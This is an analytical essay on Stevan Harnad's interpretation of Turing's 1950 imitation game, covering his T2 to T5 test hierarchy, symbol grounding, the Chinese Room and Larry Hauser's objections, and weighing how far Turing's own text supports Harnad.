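# Stevan Harnad on what the Turing test is for

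## What did Turing propose in 1950, and why is its purpose disputed?

The Turing test grew out of a paper that the English mathematician Alan Turing published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. In its best-known form, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to work out which is which. Readers have disagreed ever since about what it would show if the questioner could not tell them apart. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gives one of the more demanding answers, that the test is the working method of a science of the mind that does not yet exist. His case rests partly on what Turing wrote, which supports conflicting readings.

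### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opens with the question "Can machines think?" and drops it within a paragraph. The obvious way to begin would be to define "machine" and "think". But if the definitions have to follow common usage, he reasons, then the answer will have to come from "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll", and that is absurd. So he replaces the question with one about a game. (The replacement did not stick with everybody. As The New Atlantis points out, the anthology that brought the paper to a wide public in 1956 silently retitled it "Can a Machine Think?")

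The imitation game is first played by three people, without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, sits in another. C knows the two players only as X and Y and must work out, by questioning them, which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make C decide wrongly. If C asks about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help C, and Turing thinks her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C should ignore the other player, but the man can say the same. The answers are typed, ideally over a teleprinter, so that C can't use the players' voices to tell them apart.

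Turing then has a machine take the man's part. He replaces his original question with whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. The new question compares two error rates. If interrogators mix up the man and the woman in three games out of ten, a machine does well when they are wrong about as often in games with the machine.

Turing is careless about who competes against the machine. On a literal reading, the woman remains as player B and the computer has to pass for a woman, but a few pages later he restates the question with a man as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* agrees with most commentators, who think he meant the computer to pass for a human being, competing against a human of either sex. The philosopher Susan Sterrett, among others, disagrees.

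Turing's sample dialogue suggests the range of questions he had in mind. The interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the player answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he says that a machine built for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

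Turing also raises an objection that he calls "a very strong one": a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could lose the game. He replies only that if a machine can play the game satisfactorily, the objection need not trouble anyone.

### The passages on which readings divide

Turing likes the typed format because it draws "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He sees no point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin, and he does not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast of their charms, strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Under these rules, the interrogator cannot see the machine or ask it to pick something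 up, catch a ball or look out of the window. Much of the later argument is about whether Turing wanted to exclude both the machine's appearance and these physical tasks, or only its appearance. His biographer Andrew Hodges thinks that Turing "showed the least certainty" on this point.

Turing would like to allow machines built by any engineering technique into the game, including those whose builders cannot properly explain how they work because their method was "largely experimental". He would also like to exclude "men born in the usual manner". These wishes conflict, because a biologist might one day grow a whole person from a single skin cell, and nobody would call that constructing a thinking machine. He therefore admits only digital computers.

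Turing denies that restricting the test to digital computers is as drastic as it looks. He describes a digital computer as having a store that holds data and instructions, an executive unit that performs individual operations, and a control that ensures the instructions are followed in the right order. Given enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, one such computer can mimic any "discrete-state machine", one that jumps between definite states as a light switch does. He concedes that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, but answers that the interrogator could not exploit the difference through typed replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the restriction matters mainly to Turing's forecast, since an animal, an alien or an analogue computer that passed would have as good a claim to intelligence as a digital computer.

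In the paper's most quoted sentence, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play well enough that the average questioner would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Many people have taken the implied error rate of at least 30 per cent as the test's pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against this reading on the ground that the percentage and the five minutes are part of the prediction and the test does not fix either.

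Turing's own remarks do not quite settle what the test is for. Early on he imagines someone proposing to run the experiment at once, with several interrogators and statistics on their verdicts, and he answers that the real issue is whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well". Yet he later writes that the only really satisfactory support for his view will come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. In the same paragraph as the 70 per cent figure, he also predicts that by then people will speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", although he had earlier refused to let the use of words decide whether machines can think.

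Turing discusses consciousness in response to Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon who had argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replies that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. He calls this the solipsist point of view. He allows that it may be the most logical one to hold, but says it makes conversation difficult, so people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

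Philosophers call the difficulty he is describing the other-minds problem. Suppose a friend comes home from the dentist and says that the injection has worn off and her jaw aches. You believe her because you have heard what she said and seen her wince, but you cannot feel her ache yourself. A brain scan would not solve the problem, since researchers only learned which patterns go with pain by relying on people who told them when it hurt. You have to infer everything that anyone else thinks or feels. With friends you hardly notice the inference, because they behave much as you would in their place. If a machine behaved in the same way, you would notice it again, and somebody would have to either accept the behaviour as good enough evidence in both cases or explain why it is good enough in only one.

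Turing thinks Jefferson would change his mind if he could question the machine. He imagines an oral examination in which the machine has written a sonnet with the line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. If a machine could keep answering like this, Turing doubts that Jefferson would still call it "an easy contrivance". He does not deny that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he denies that anyone has to solve it before answering the question about the game.

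Turing's closing pages discuss how to build a machine that could win the imitation game. He admits that he has no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimates that sixty people might write the program in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away. He suggests that it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind and educate it, partly by rewards and punishments. The teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to learn about minds by building one.

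Turing first says that we need not worry too much about whether the child machine has legs or eyes. He cites Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, to show that education requires only some way for teacher and pupil to communicate. On the last page he considers two ways to start. One is to teach the machine an abstract activity such as chess. The other is to give it "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He does not know which is right and would try both.

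### Harnad's two texts

According to the University of Southampton's *Emeritus Professor Stevan Harnad*, Harnad was born in Budapest, studied psychology at McGill and Princeton, and founded the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1978, editing it until 2002. He has held professorships at Southampton and at the Université du Québec à Montréal. Two of his many writings on Turing, sixteen years apart, state most directly what he thinks the test is for.

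The earlier paper, *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad 1992), is a two-page piece in the October 1992 issue of the *SIGART Bulletin*, the newsletter of an American association's special interest group on artificial intelligence. Less than a year earlier, on 8 November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston had hosted the first contest for the Loebner Prize. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, its promoters billed the contest as the first actual administration of the Turing test. Harnad's title expresses his objection to understanding Turing's proposal in that way.

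The later text, *The Annotation Game* (Harnad, 2008), comments on the whole of Turing's paper, quoting and replying to it passage by passage from the opening sentence to the remarks on telepathy. Harnad was circulating a draft in 2004, when the book that was to contain it was called *The Turing Test Sourcebook*. Springer published the book in 2008 as *Parsing the Turing Test*. One of its editors, the psychologist Robert Epstein, had organised the 1991 contest.

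The book reprints Turing's paper with three sets of notes beneath it, including a shortened version of Harnad's that he calls "Bowdlerized". The book's errors begin in the first note. Harnad describes thinking as an internal state, "its correlates empirically observable as neural activity", but the book prints the ungrammatical "It correlates empirically observable as neural activity". Harnad's own full version is the safer guide to what he meant.

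### A game, a definition or a method

The word "game" has long influenced how people describe Turing's test. The magazine Nautilus, for instance, calls it a test of "a computer's ability to disguise itself as a human agent". Much in the rules supports this description. The man lies about his hair, the machine deliberately gets sums wrong, and the score is the number of times the interrogator judges wrongly.

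Ayse Pinar Saygin, whose notes appear alongside Harnad's in Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), thinks it is "pretty clear" that Turing was offering an operational definition of machine thought. An operational definition fixes a term's meaning by a procedure anyone can carry out, as when a psychologist defines hunger as a certain number of hours without food. In his foreword to the book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett also describes a "simple operational test", which Turing hoped would be a "conversation-stopper" but which had the opposite effect.

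Turing may not have had one settled purpose. Hodges traces the game to Turing's earlier plea for "fair play" for machines. Turing was answering people who used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that minds can do what machines cannot. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading passages of the paper aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle" (Copeland 2004, *The Essential Turing*). Gandy thought Turing meant the paper less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as propaganda to persuade people to take computers seriously.

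Harnad recognizes Turing's jokes and thinks they have misled people. He and other readers disagree about whether the test is a game of deception, a definition of thinking or a scientific method. If it is a game, passing shows that a machine can fool people. If it is a definition, a machine that passes thinks by definition. If it is a method, a machine that passes gives its builders a candidate explanation of how people do what they do.

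## What does Harnad think the test measures?

Harnad thinks the test measures what a candidate is able to do, and that nobody has anything better to go on when deciding whether someone else has a mind. In his 1992 paper, Harnad argues for this with a pen-pal whom you have written to all your life and never met. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. From a lifetime of letters, you would infer that your pen-pal has a mind.
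2. His looks and his biology play no part in the inference.
3. Because of the other-minds problem, what he writes is all you have to go on.
4. Suppose that a machine could write letters for a lifetime and nobody could tell them from a person's.
5. Then it would be arbitrary to deny that the machine has a mind just because it is a machine.

The conclusion concerns what you are entitled to say about the machine. It doesn't establish that the machine has a mind, and Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, agrees that Turing didn't prove this. The argument also doesn't need a definition of intelligence. Harnad thinks anyone could see that people had intelligence and the machines of 1992 didn't.

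Step 2 looks the most vulnerable. You have never seen your pen-pal, but you have always assumed that he is human, and your belief that he has a mind may rest partly on that assumption. You might reason that you have a brain and a mind, and he has a brain, so he probably has a mind too. In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, the philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) finds this reasoning too weak to support our confidence in other people's minds, because it generalises from a single case. Hauser is a critic of Harnad but supports him on this point.

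### Why the test has to be total

Harnad thinks the machine must have the capacity to carry on "for a lifetime, if need be", with anyone, though nobody has to run the experiment for seventy years. He dismisses percentages of fooled judges as "numerology". He writes that a "plane" that can only fall, jump or taxi along the ground is no plane at all, and that gliding is of interest only if it can scale up to autonomous flight. He thinks the same about a machine that can do only some of what people do.

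Harnad has a better reason for totality than the comparison with planes, which is that the more a machine has to do, the more likely it is to work as we do. Engineers can usually get a machine to do one small thing in many ways, most of them unrelated to how people do it. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, compares this to devising laws of motion that cover only some motions of some objects. You could invent endless such laws, and nearly all of them would be wrong. In autumn 2025 he gave his students a more everyday example on the course page *2b. Harnad, S. (2008) The Annotation Game* (2025). There may be many ways for a machine to play the video game Pong, probably fewer for it to play both Pong and chess, and probably a lot fewer for it to play both and hold a lifelong conversation as well.

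"Everything" here means what any normal person can do. The machine does not have to match Einstein or reproduce any particular person's life.

In 2008 Harnad also separated two criteria that he thinks people often confuse. The empirical criterion, which is for scientists to judge, is whether the candidate has the same performance capacity as a person. The intuitive criterion is whether anything about how the candidate performs gives it away as a machine. Everyone applies the intuitive criterion to other people in everyday life, mostly without noticing.

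A machine can meet either the empirical or the intuitive criterion without meeting the other. A machine that could do everything we can, but always waited exactly two seconds before answering, would meet the empirical criterion and fail the intuitive one. A charming program that changed the subject whenever it couldn't answer might fool many judges with very little capacity. The empirical criterion matters more because a capacity is something for a theory to explain, whereas a judge's impression depends partly on the judge. People are also generous judges, and Harnad remarks that some are loath to pull the plug on "cyberplants".

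Harnad still keeps the intuitive criterion, and in 2001 he thought it might be almost as important as the empirical one. People may pick up subtle signs that a theory of overall capacity would miss. He also argues that unless the comparison is with someone who has a mind, the test is only an open-ended catalogue of what some machine can do.

### Five levels and one question

Harnad ranks tests by how much of a person the candidate has to match. The bottom level is written t1 rather than T1, with a small "t" for "toy", because a machine that can do only one thing is not yet a candidate. The question about the moon in this table is based on one of his examples.

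| Level | What has to match a person | "Is the moon visible tonight?" |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | One task, such as chess | A chess program cannot take the question |
| T2 | Everything a person can do in written conversation | It can discuss the moon and calculate when it rises, but it cannot go and look |
| T3 | T2, plus everything a person can do by perceiving and acting in the world | It goes outside, looks up and reports back |
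| T4 | T3, plus internal structure and function, though possibly in synthetic materials | It does the same, and a neuroscientist's instruments record what they would record in a person |
| T5 | T4, plus physical make-up down to the last molecule | It does the same, with a body that no chemist could tell from a human one |

A T2 machine could decline a request once without revealing that it is a machine, since a person might be ill in bed, but it would have more trouble over a lifetime. Harnad points out that if you enclosed a flower with its birthday letter, it could not tell you the flower's colour, or even that you had sent one, unless your letter mentioned it. Engineers could give the machine a camera, but then it would no longer be just a computer.

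From T3 upwards, the answer about the moon stays the same, and only what an investigator would find inside the candidate changes. The boundaries between levels are not sharp. Harnad asks whether blushing belongs to T3 or T4 and leaves the question open. His 1992 label TTTT covered both neurons and molecules, so it overlapped with both of the levels he later called T4 and T5.

### From letters to robots

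Harnad's simplest reason for moving from T2 to T3 is that people can do much more than write letters, so T2 is not a total test of what they can do. His two other reasons concern whether a machine that only handles words could mean anything by them.

One is symbol grounding. In 1990 Harnad illustrated the problem with someone trying to learn Chinese, with no prior knowledge of it, from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces the problem this way. The learner could work out which strings of characters go with which others but never find out what any of them stands for. Harnad thinks a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, because the people who read the letters it writes supply their meaning. To get out of this circle of definitions, a system has to connect at least some of its words to things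 through its own ability to pick those things out, recognise them and handle them. He does not think that attaching a camera and an arm to a computer would be enough, because the connection may need components that do not work by manipulating symbols. In 1991 he offers modest evidence that verbal capacity depends on robotic capacity. Many species can find their way about the world without language, and he knows of none that has language without being able to do so. In 2001 he calls this dependence a hypothesis that could be wrong.

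The other reason is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines carrying out by hand every step of a computer program that passes T2 in Chinese. His replies are as good as the computer's, but he understands none of them. If running the right program were enough for understanding, whatever ran it, he would understand Chinese. Defenders of AI answered that the whole system understands, even if Searle does not. Harnad calls this hand-waving, since Searle could memorise the rules and then be the whole system. But Harnad applies the argument more narrowly than Searle did. It works only because Searle can become the candidate, and he can do that only if the candidate is nothing more than a program. He could not do the same with a robot that sees. If he received the output of its camera, he would not be doing everything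 the robot does, and if he looked at the objects himself, he would see them. Harnad concludes that the Chinese Room shows that a purely computational machine could pass T2 without understanding, but that the argument does not apply to T3.

In 1992 Harnad guessed that there would be no need to go on to T4. He thought T3 already constrains the builders about as tightly as evolution was constrained, because survival and reproduction depend largely on performance, and natural selection "can no more read minds than we can".

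In 2001 he added a thought experiment in which you learn that your nine close friends of forty years are all man-made. Three match people only at T3, three match at T4 and three at T5. All of them cry when you hurt them, though three do not bleed and three bleed the wrong kind of blood. Harnad asks which of them may safely lose their civil rights, and expects you to answer that none may. That seems right, but it is mainly a judgement about the risk of wronging a friend. It would be just as sensible if the nine worked in nine different ways, so it gives little support to the claim that T3 is enough to tell us how people work. Harnad does allow that brain research could supply clues. If some chemical turned out to be essential for passing T3, engineers would want to know, but T3 would remain the deciding test.

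### A machine its builders understand

Harnad excludes human clones from the test because they would pass at every level, yet cognitive scientists would learn nothing from them. He counts any system that obeys cause and effect as a machine, which includes clones, but nobody designed them and nobody knows how they work. He requires that we build the candidate, or at least have a full causal understanding of it.

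The pen-pal argument has no such condition. If a clone wrote to you for a lifetime, you would rightly infer that it had a mind. Harnad needs the condition because he wants the test to serve reverse-engineering. His National Humanities Center essay *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011) states the method most plainly: design a robot that can do anything a normal human being can do, and whatever mechanism gives it that capacity will explain how we do it. In *Codes, communication and cognition* (2019), he draws a parallel with the heart. An artificial heart that pumps blood passes the Turing test for hearts. A computer simulation of a heart can't pump blood, but engineers can use it to design a device that can.

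Turing was willing to admit machines whose makers could not explain how they worked. In his 2008 commentary, Harnad replies that such a machine would be good enough for AI, whose goal he takes to be a useful tool, but not for cognitive modelling, whose goal is to explain how people think. In 2025 he drew the distinction differently. Answering a student on *2b. Harnad, S. (2008) The Annotation Game*, he said that it depends on what the machines can do, such as serving food versus passing T2 or T3, and not on whether we understand them. Using the test to explain thinking requires the 2008 distinction, because a successful candidate that nobody understands would leave scientists with both the machine and human thinking unexplained.

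### Doing and feeling

Harnad thinks that if engineers built a T3 robot and fully understood how it worked, they would have explained everything people can do but nothing about why doing it feels like something. In the passages marked as his own in *The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)*, a weblog post from July 2025, he credits Turing with openly conceding this.

Harnad distinguishes two problems. The other-minds problem is about whether a candidate feels, and for that, he writes, complete lifelong indistinguishability is "close enough". The test does not help with what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem, which is how and why anything feels at all. The "easy problem" is to explain what organisms can do. It is easy only in the sense that Harnad sees no reason why ordinary science should fail at it.

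He illustrates this in passages he wrote himself in *Exchange with ChatGPT on the "Easy" and "Hard" Problem of Cognitive Science*. Suppose researchers found a brain chemical that organisms secrete only while they are feeling something, and that no robot could pass T3 without it. They would then know that the chemical is needed for doing what we do, but not why its work has to come with a feeling. Harnad gives the general reason in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), arguing that once a mechanism accounts for all the doing, feeling has no part left to play in the explanation.

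Philosophers who hold that feelings are brain processes would object that a feeling does whatever the brain process does. Harnad rejects this view. If the view is true, a successful candidate might explain more than he expects. He thinks that a robot that passed T3 would feel, as he says in a post on the weblog page that opens with *Propositionality*, but he admits that he has no idea why it would have to.

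### Hauser's objection

In 1991 Harnad wrote that there is "no evidence for me that anyone else but me has a mind", and he ruled out even the high probability that scientists settle for. In the same paper he recommended T3 as the most likely route to "the true necessary and sufficient physical conditions for having a mind". Hauser replied that these two positions are inconsistent. If neither T2 nor T3 is evidence of a mind, he argued, T3 cannot be better evidence than T2, and if T3 leads to the true conditions for having a mind, passing it must be evidence of one.

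Hauser found a second conflict in the grounding hypothesis. If a machine needs robotic capacities to converse like a person, then conversation alone can show whether it has them, and T3 is unnecessary. If it does not need them, T3 is a bad test of whether it can converse. Hauser would keep Turing's original test, count a pass as strong evidence of thought, and drop the assumption that private experience settles who understands what.

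Harnad answered in a 2001 footnote, at a referee's request. His answer is good on grounding. Even if only a machine with robotic capacities could pass T2, its builders would still have to work out how to give it those capacities, and T3 tests that work directly. A robot is also easier to catch out than a pen-pal, because the judge has more evidence.

His answer about evidence is weaker. He maintains that we can never have positive evidence of consciousness in anyone else, but allows that failing the test could count as negative evidence. Probability does not permit this combination. Your confidence that a robot has a mind, before you test it, has to be the average of what it would be after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is:

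P(mind) = P(pass) × P(mind | pass) + P(fail) × P(mind | fail)

Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a robot has a mind, give it one chance in five of passing the test, and would lower your estimate to 1 per cent if it failed. Then you must raise your estimate to 46 per cent if it passes. So if failing counts as evidence against a mind, passing counts as evidence for one, and Hauser is right that the test supplies evidence. Harnad could reply that by "evidence" he means something he can check for himself, as he says in 1991, but that claim is much weaker than his original sentence suggests.

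Harnad has since moved closer to Hauser. On another page of the 2025 course, *2a. Turing, A.M. (1950) Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2025), he responds to a student worried about other minds. He says that physics and biology offer only very high probability, and asks why cognitive science should need more.

Hauser also disputes that T3 escapes the Chinese Room. Some people with brain damage can correctly answer questions about objects in front of them while reporting that they see nothing, a condition called blindsight. Searle might stand in for the robot's camera in the same way, taking in the light without consciously seeing. The thought experiment would then threaten either both T2 and T3 or neither. Harnad's footnote does not mention blindsight, but its argument could serve as a reply. A robot's body is not a program that anything else can run, so Searle cannot become the robot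 and report whether it understands. This protects T3 from Searle's argument but does not show that the robot understands anything.

### Two machines that both pass

In 2025, one of Harnad's students raised a different worry, that a machine might pass the test and still be unlike us inside. The student compared this to trying to learn how doors work by building one out of metal sheets that an electric pulley lifts on command. That door would let people in and out and keep the heat in, as other doors do, but building it would teach you nothing about hinges.

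The example is a little unfair to Harnad, because the metal door does only a few of the things an ordinary door does. You can't slam it or prop it open with a foot. Harnad insists on totality because each further demand rules out some mechanisms, but more than one could still remain. In his replies to the class, he says himself that evolution has produced more than one way to see and to move. This also weakens his 1992 guess, because it means the pressure to perform has not always led to a single design.

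Harnad answers that every science has this problem. In 2008 he wrote that scientists would choose between several successful machines as they choose between theories, by asking which is best overall. In *Exchange with ChatGPT on the "Easy" and "Hard" Problem of Cognitive Science* he imagines six solutions that all work and says they would be equivalent, with "nothing more to tweak and test". Physicists would be in the same position if several final theories fitted every observation.

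The comparison holds only when there are no more observations to make. If six robots had all passed T3, researchers could still apply T4, which means looking inside human brains to see which of the robots, if any, works in the same way. In 1992 Harnad listed as open questions whether there is more than one way to pass T3 and, if so, whether we would need T4 to pick out the candidate with the mind. To explain how people in particular do what they do, we would need T4 as soon as two different machines passed T3.

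## Does Turing's text support Harnad's reading?

In his 2008 commentary, Harnad describes T3, the robotic test, as the one Turing "really intended (or should have!)". The phrase combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, that Turing intended T3, is historical, and what he wrote and said can largely settle it. The second, that he should have intended it, depends on which test would best help to explain the mind, and Harnad could be right about that even if Turing would have disagreed. The commentary alternates between the two claims and supports the second much better.

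### "Game" and "imitation"

Harnad thinks both words in Turing's term "the imitation game" were badly chosen. In his view, "game" suggests caprice and "imitation" suggests fakery, whereas Turing was proposing "a rigorous empirical methodology" for testing theories of what people can do. In 2025, on the course page *2a. Turing, A.M. (1950) Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Harnad told a student that the test "is neither imitation nor a game".

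Parts of Turing's 1950 paper support Harnad's reading. Turing points out that examiners already play the game, without the second player, when they use an oral examination to find out whether somebody understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He also considers whether a machine might do better with some strategy other than behaving like a person. He doubts it and, without going into the theory of the game, assumes that the machine should try to give the answers a person would naturally give, so that it would win by doing what people do.

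The best support comes from outside the paper. Turing ended a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, by saying that the attempt to make a thinking machine would help us greatly in finding out how we think ourselves. This is very close to Harnad's idea of reverse-engineering, although Turing credited the attempt to build the machine, not the test.

But deception is part of the test as Turing describes it. His machine makes its arithmetical mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He described the test again in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In a passage from it that the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes, the machine "has to try and pretend to be a man" and passes only if the pretence is reasonably convincing. Turing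 would also let it use tricks, such as waiting a bit before answering or making spelling mistakes. This is awkward for Harnad, whose 1992 title says that the test is not a trick.

Harnad could reply that a machine educated like a child would not need tricks. Near the end of the 1950 paper, Turing suggests that a machine does not perform what it has learnt with complete certainty, so human fallibility should come without special coaching. (In the printed text, the fallibility is "omitted" in a natural way, but the sense seems to require the opposite.) Even so, a machine that adds faultlessly would have to hide this to pass as a person. Harnad is therefore right that Turing was serious, but what Turing proposed included pretending.

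### Typed answers and practical demonstrations

Harnad thinks Turing used typed messages to hide the machine's appearance, not to stop it from acting in the world. If Turing had meant the ban on practical demonstrations to exclude T3, it would be "a fatal flaw", Harnad writes, "but I doubt he meant that". Harnad takes conversation to be only an example of performance, and says Turing set the test's limits in the wrong place because he "simply did not think this through".

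Turing's wording counts against Harnad's reading. His players may boast about their charm, strength or heroism but need not demonstrate them. Charm may be partly a matter of looks, but strength and heroism show in what somebody does. Turing's example of a man losing a race against an aeroplane is also about what somebody does. Turing says that the conditions of the game "make these disabilities irrelevant", so he is setting aside some kinds of performance along with appearance. On the last page he hopes that machines will compete with people in "all purely intellectual fields", which is narrower than everything people can do.

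Turing had also considered giving a machine a body. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, he described replacing every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, mechanical hands and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and he thought it would be a serious danger to ordinary citizens there. He wrote that this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but "altogether too slow and impracticable". He preferred to start with a brain that had little or no body and try it on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these because it is the most human, but he feared that it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible.

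That last remark is close to Harnad's own view. The 1948 report is good evidence that Turing connected language with the senses, and it makes T3 look like a natural extension of his ideas. But it is also good evidence against Harnad's explanation of why Turing left T3 out, because it shows that Turing had thought about robots and put them aside as impractical. He returns to sense organs on the last page of the 1950 paper, again while discussing how to educate a machine. He never suggests that the interrogator should test whether the machine can see or walk.

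In his 1950 paper, Turing thinks people use most of their brain's storage to keep visual impressions, and only a very small fraction for the higher kinds of thinking. He would therefore be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits to play the game, "at any rate against a blind man". He apparently adds this qualification because he suspects that what a sighted player has seen will affect how he talks, and that a machine without such memories might need more storage to keep up. Harnad makes a similar point when he asks whether a pen-pal who had never seen or handled anything could keep up a correspondence about the practical details of doing so.

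The distinction Harnad would draw between appearance and performance is still sensible. A closed door hides the machine from the interrogator, but it also prevents the machine from seeing or touching anything outside. A hatch in the door could easily give the machine access to objects while keeping it hidden. The interrogator could pass through a tray of mixed buttons, ask the player to sort them by colour, and inspect the returned tray to learn something about what the player can do without learning anything about what it looks like.

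Turing's remarks in the 1952 discussion fit this line well. He wanted to separate the properties of a brain that matter to the question from those that don't, such as its having the consistency of cold porridge. In 2001 Harnad guessed that Turing had avoided robots because their looks would prejudice the judges. That is more plausible than the idea that Turing hadn't thought about the matter, though the 1948 report suggests that cost and difficulty counted for at least as much.

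### Only digital computers

Turing first says that he wants to permit every kind of engineering technique, then says that "we only permit digital computers to take part in our game". Harnad accuses him of contradicting himself and calls the restriction arbitrary and "best ignored".

Turing says openly that he is abandoning his earlier requirement, and he gives reasons, so he isn't really contradicting himself. Harnad can fairly answer that excluding people grown from a cell does not require so drastic a rule. In a March 2001 message headed *Re: Turing: Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Harnad asked why it isn't enough that we built the machine and understand how it works.

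That condition, however, is Harnad's own. In the same message he quotes Turing's wish to allow machines whose makers cannot satisfactorily describe how they operate. He comments that Turing is "simply saying" that the test has a point only if you know how the candidate works, which is nearly the reverse of what Turing said. By 2008 Harnad had corrected this and treated Turing's sentence as a difference between AI and the science of the mind. It is probably the sentence in Turing's paper that is hardest to reconcile with reading the test as a method of explanation.

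Harnad's main argument against the restriction is that a universal computer can describe nearly any physical system in symbols without acquiring that system's powers. A computer can simulate an aeroplane, calculating its lift and speed from moment to moment, but the computer doesn't fly. Similarly, a computer that simulates a robot in a virtual kitchen doesn't wash any real dishes. Harnad concludes that only a real robot can pass T3.

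This is correct about T3, but Turing was discussing typed answers, and there the comparison with flying breaks down. A simulated storm wets nobody, but a simulated calculator gives you a real sum. Turing's own example is a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities. Asked for the value of π, it might type an answer that is slightly off. A digital computer can't predict exactly which answer, but it can choose at random among these:

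| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

An interrogator who sees only the typed numbers would have great difficulty telling the two machines apart. So restricting the test to computers makes sense when it is also restricted to typing. If Harnad is right to drop either restriction, he is right to drop both.

The real disagreement is whether thinking is more like flying or more like calculating, and the aeroplane comparison cannot settle it. Harnad also argues, without relying on that comparison, that a computer without senses might be unable to keep up its side of a conversation about the world. This is an empirical prediction about T2, and Turing would not have objected to testing it. He says that the restriction to digital computers will prove unsatisfactory if, contrary to his belief, they play the game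 badly.

Harnad has better support in the text when he denies that Turing thought the mind was a digital computer. He directed his 2025 students to Turing's remark that anything governed by laws of behaviour is some sort of machine, "though not necessarily a discrete-state machine". Turing is even clearer later in the paper, where he imagines stripping away the mechanical functions of the mind like the skins of an onion and finding nothing left at the centre. In that case, he says, the whole mind would be mechanical, but not a discrete-state machine.

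### Error rates and five minutes

Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with one about how often the interrogator errs. But Harnad argues that the goal cannot be a machine that people take for a human being "statistically as often as not", because that would bring back the Gallup poll that Turing rejected.

Turing's benchmark is how often interrogators confuse the man with the woman; he didn't write "as often as not". Copeland points out that the first game is therefore part of how the second is scored. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), instead requires that judges do no better than chance after an open-ended conversation, which would mean errors in about half the games. For Harnad, no number of errors is enough, because the machine must be indistinguishable to anyone for a lifetime.

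The comparison with a Gallup poll is also unfair to Turing. A poll about what "thinking" means collects opinions, which can't be checked against anything. An interrogator who says that X is the machine is either right or wrong. You would count wrong answers in the same way to find out whether people can tell butter from margarine. If anybody ever ran Harnad's own test, and the judges couldn't tell the candidate from a person, they would do no better than guessing. Harnad should object instead to the small sample of behaviour in a five-minute chat, and on that he has a strong case.

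Harnad has changed his view of how Turing used these numbers. In the message of March 2001, he wrote that Turing formulates his test "as a kind of Opinion Poll", but that nobody should construe it that way. In 2008 he wrote that Turing rejects surveys and then "needlessly introduces the equivalent of a statistical survey as his criterion". In 2014, after the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot had passed, he reused much of the 2008 wording in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, but no longer treated the survey as part of Turing's criterion. He now called Turing's survey "a throwaway remark that is merely his personal prediction", and wrote that Turing "certainly never said, implied or intended any such thing" as a test that a machine passes by fooling 30 per cent of people for five minutes.

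The 2014 post is more accurate about the 70 per cent and the five minutes, which Turing does present as his own beliefs about the future. But "throwaway" goes too far, because Turing returns to the forecast near the end and says that only the experiment could really support it. The post also passes over the replacement question, which concerns error rates and comes several pages before Turing forecasts anything. The 2008 commentary is closer to the text on that point.

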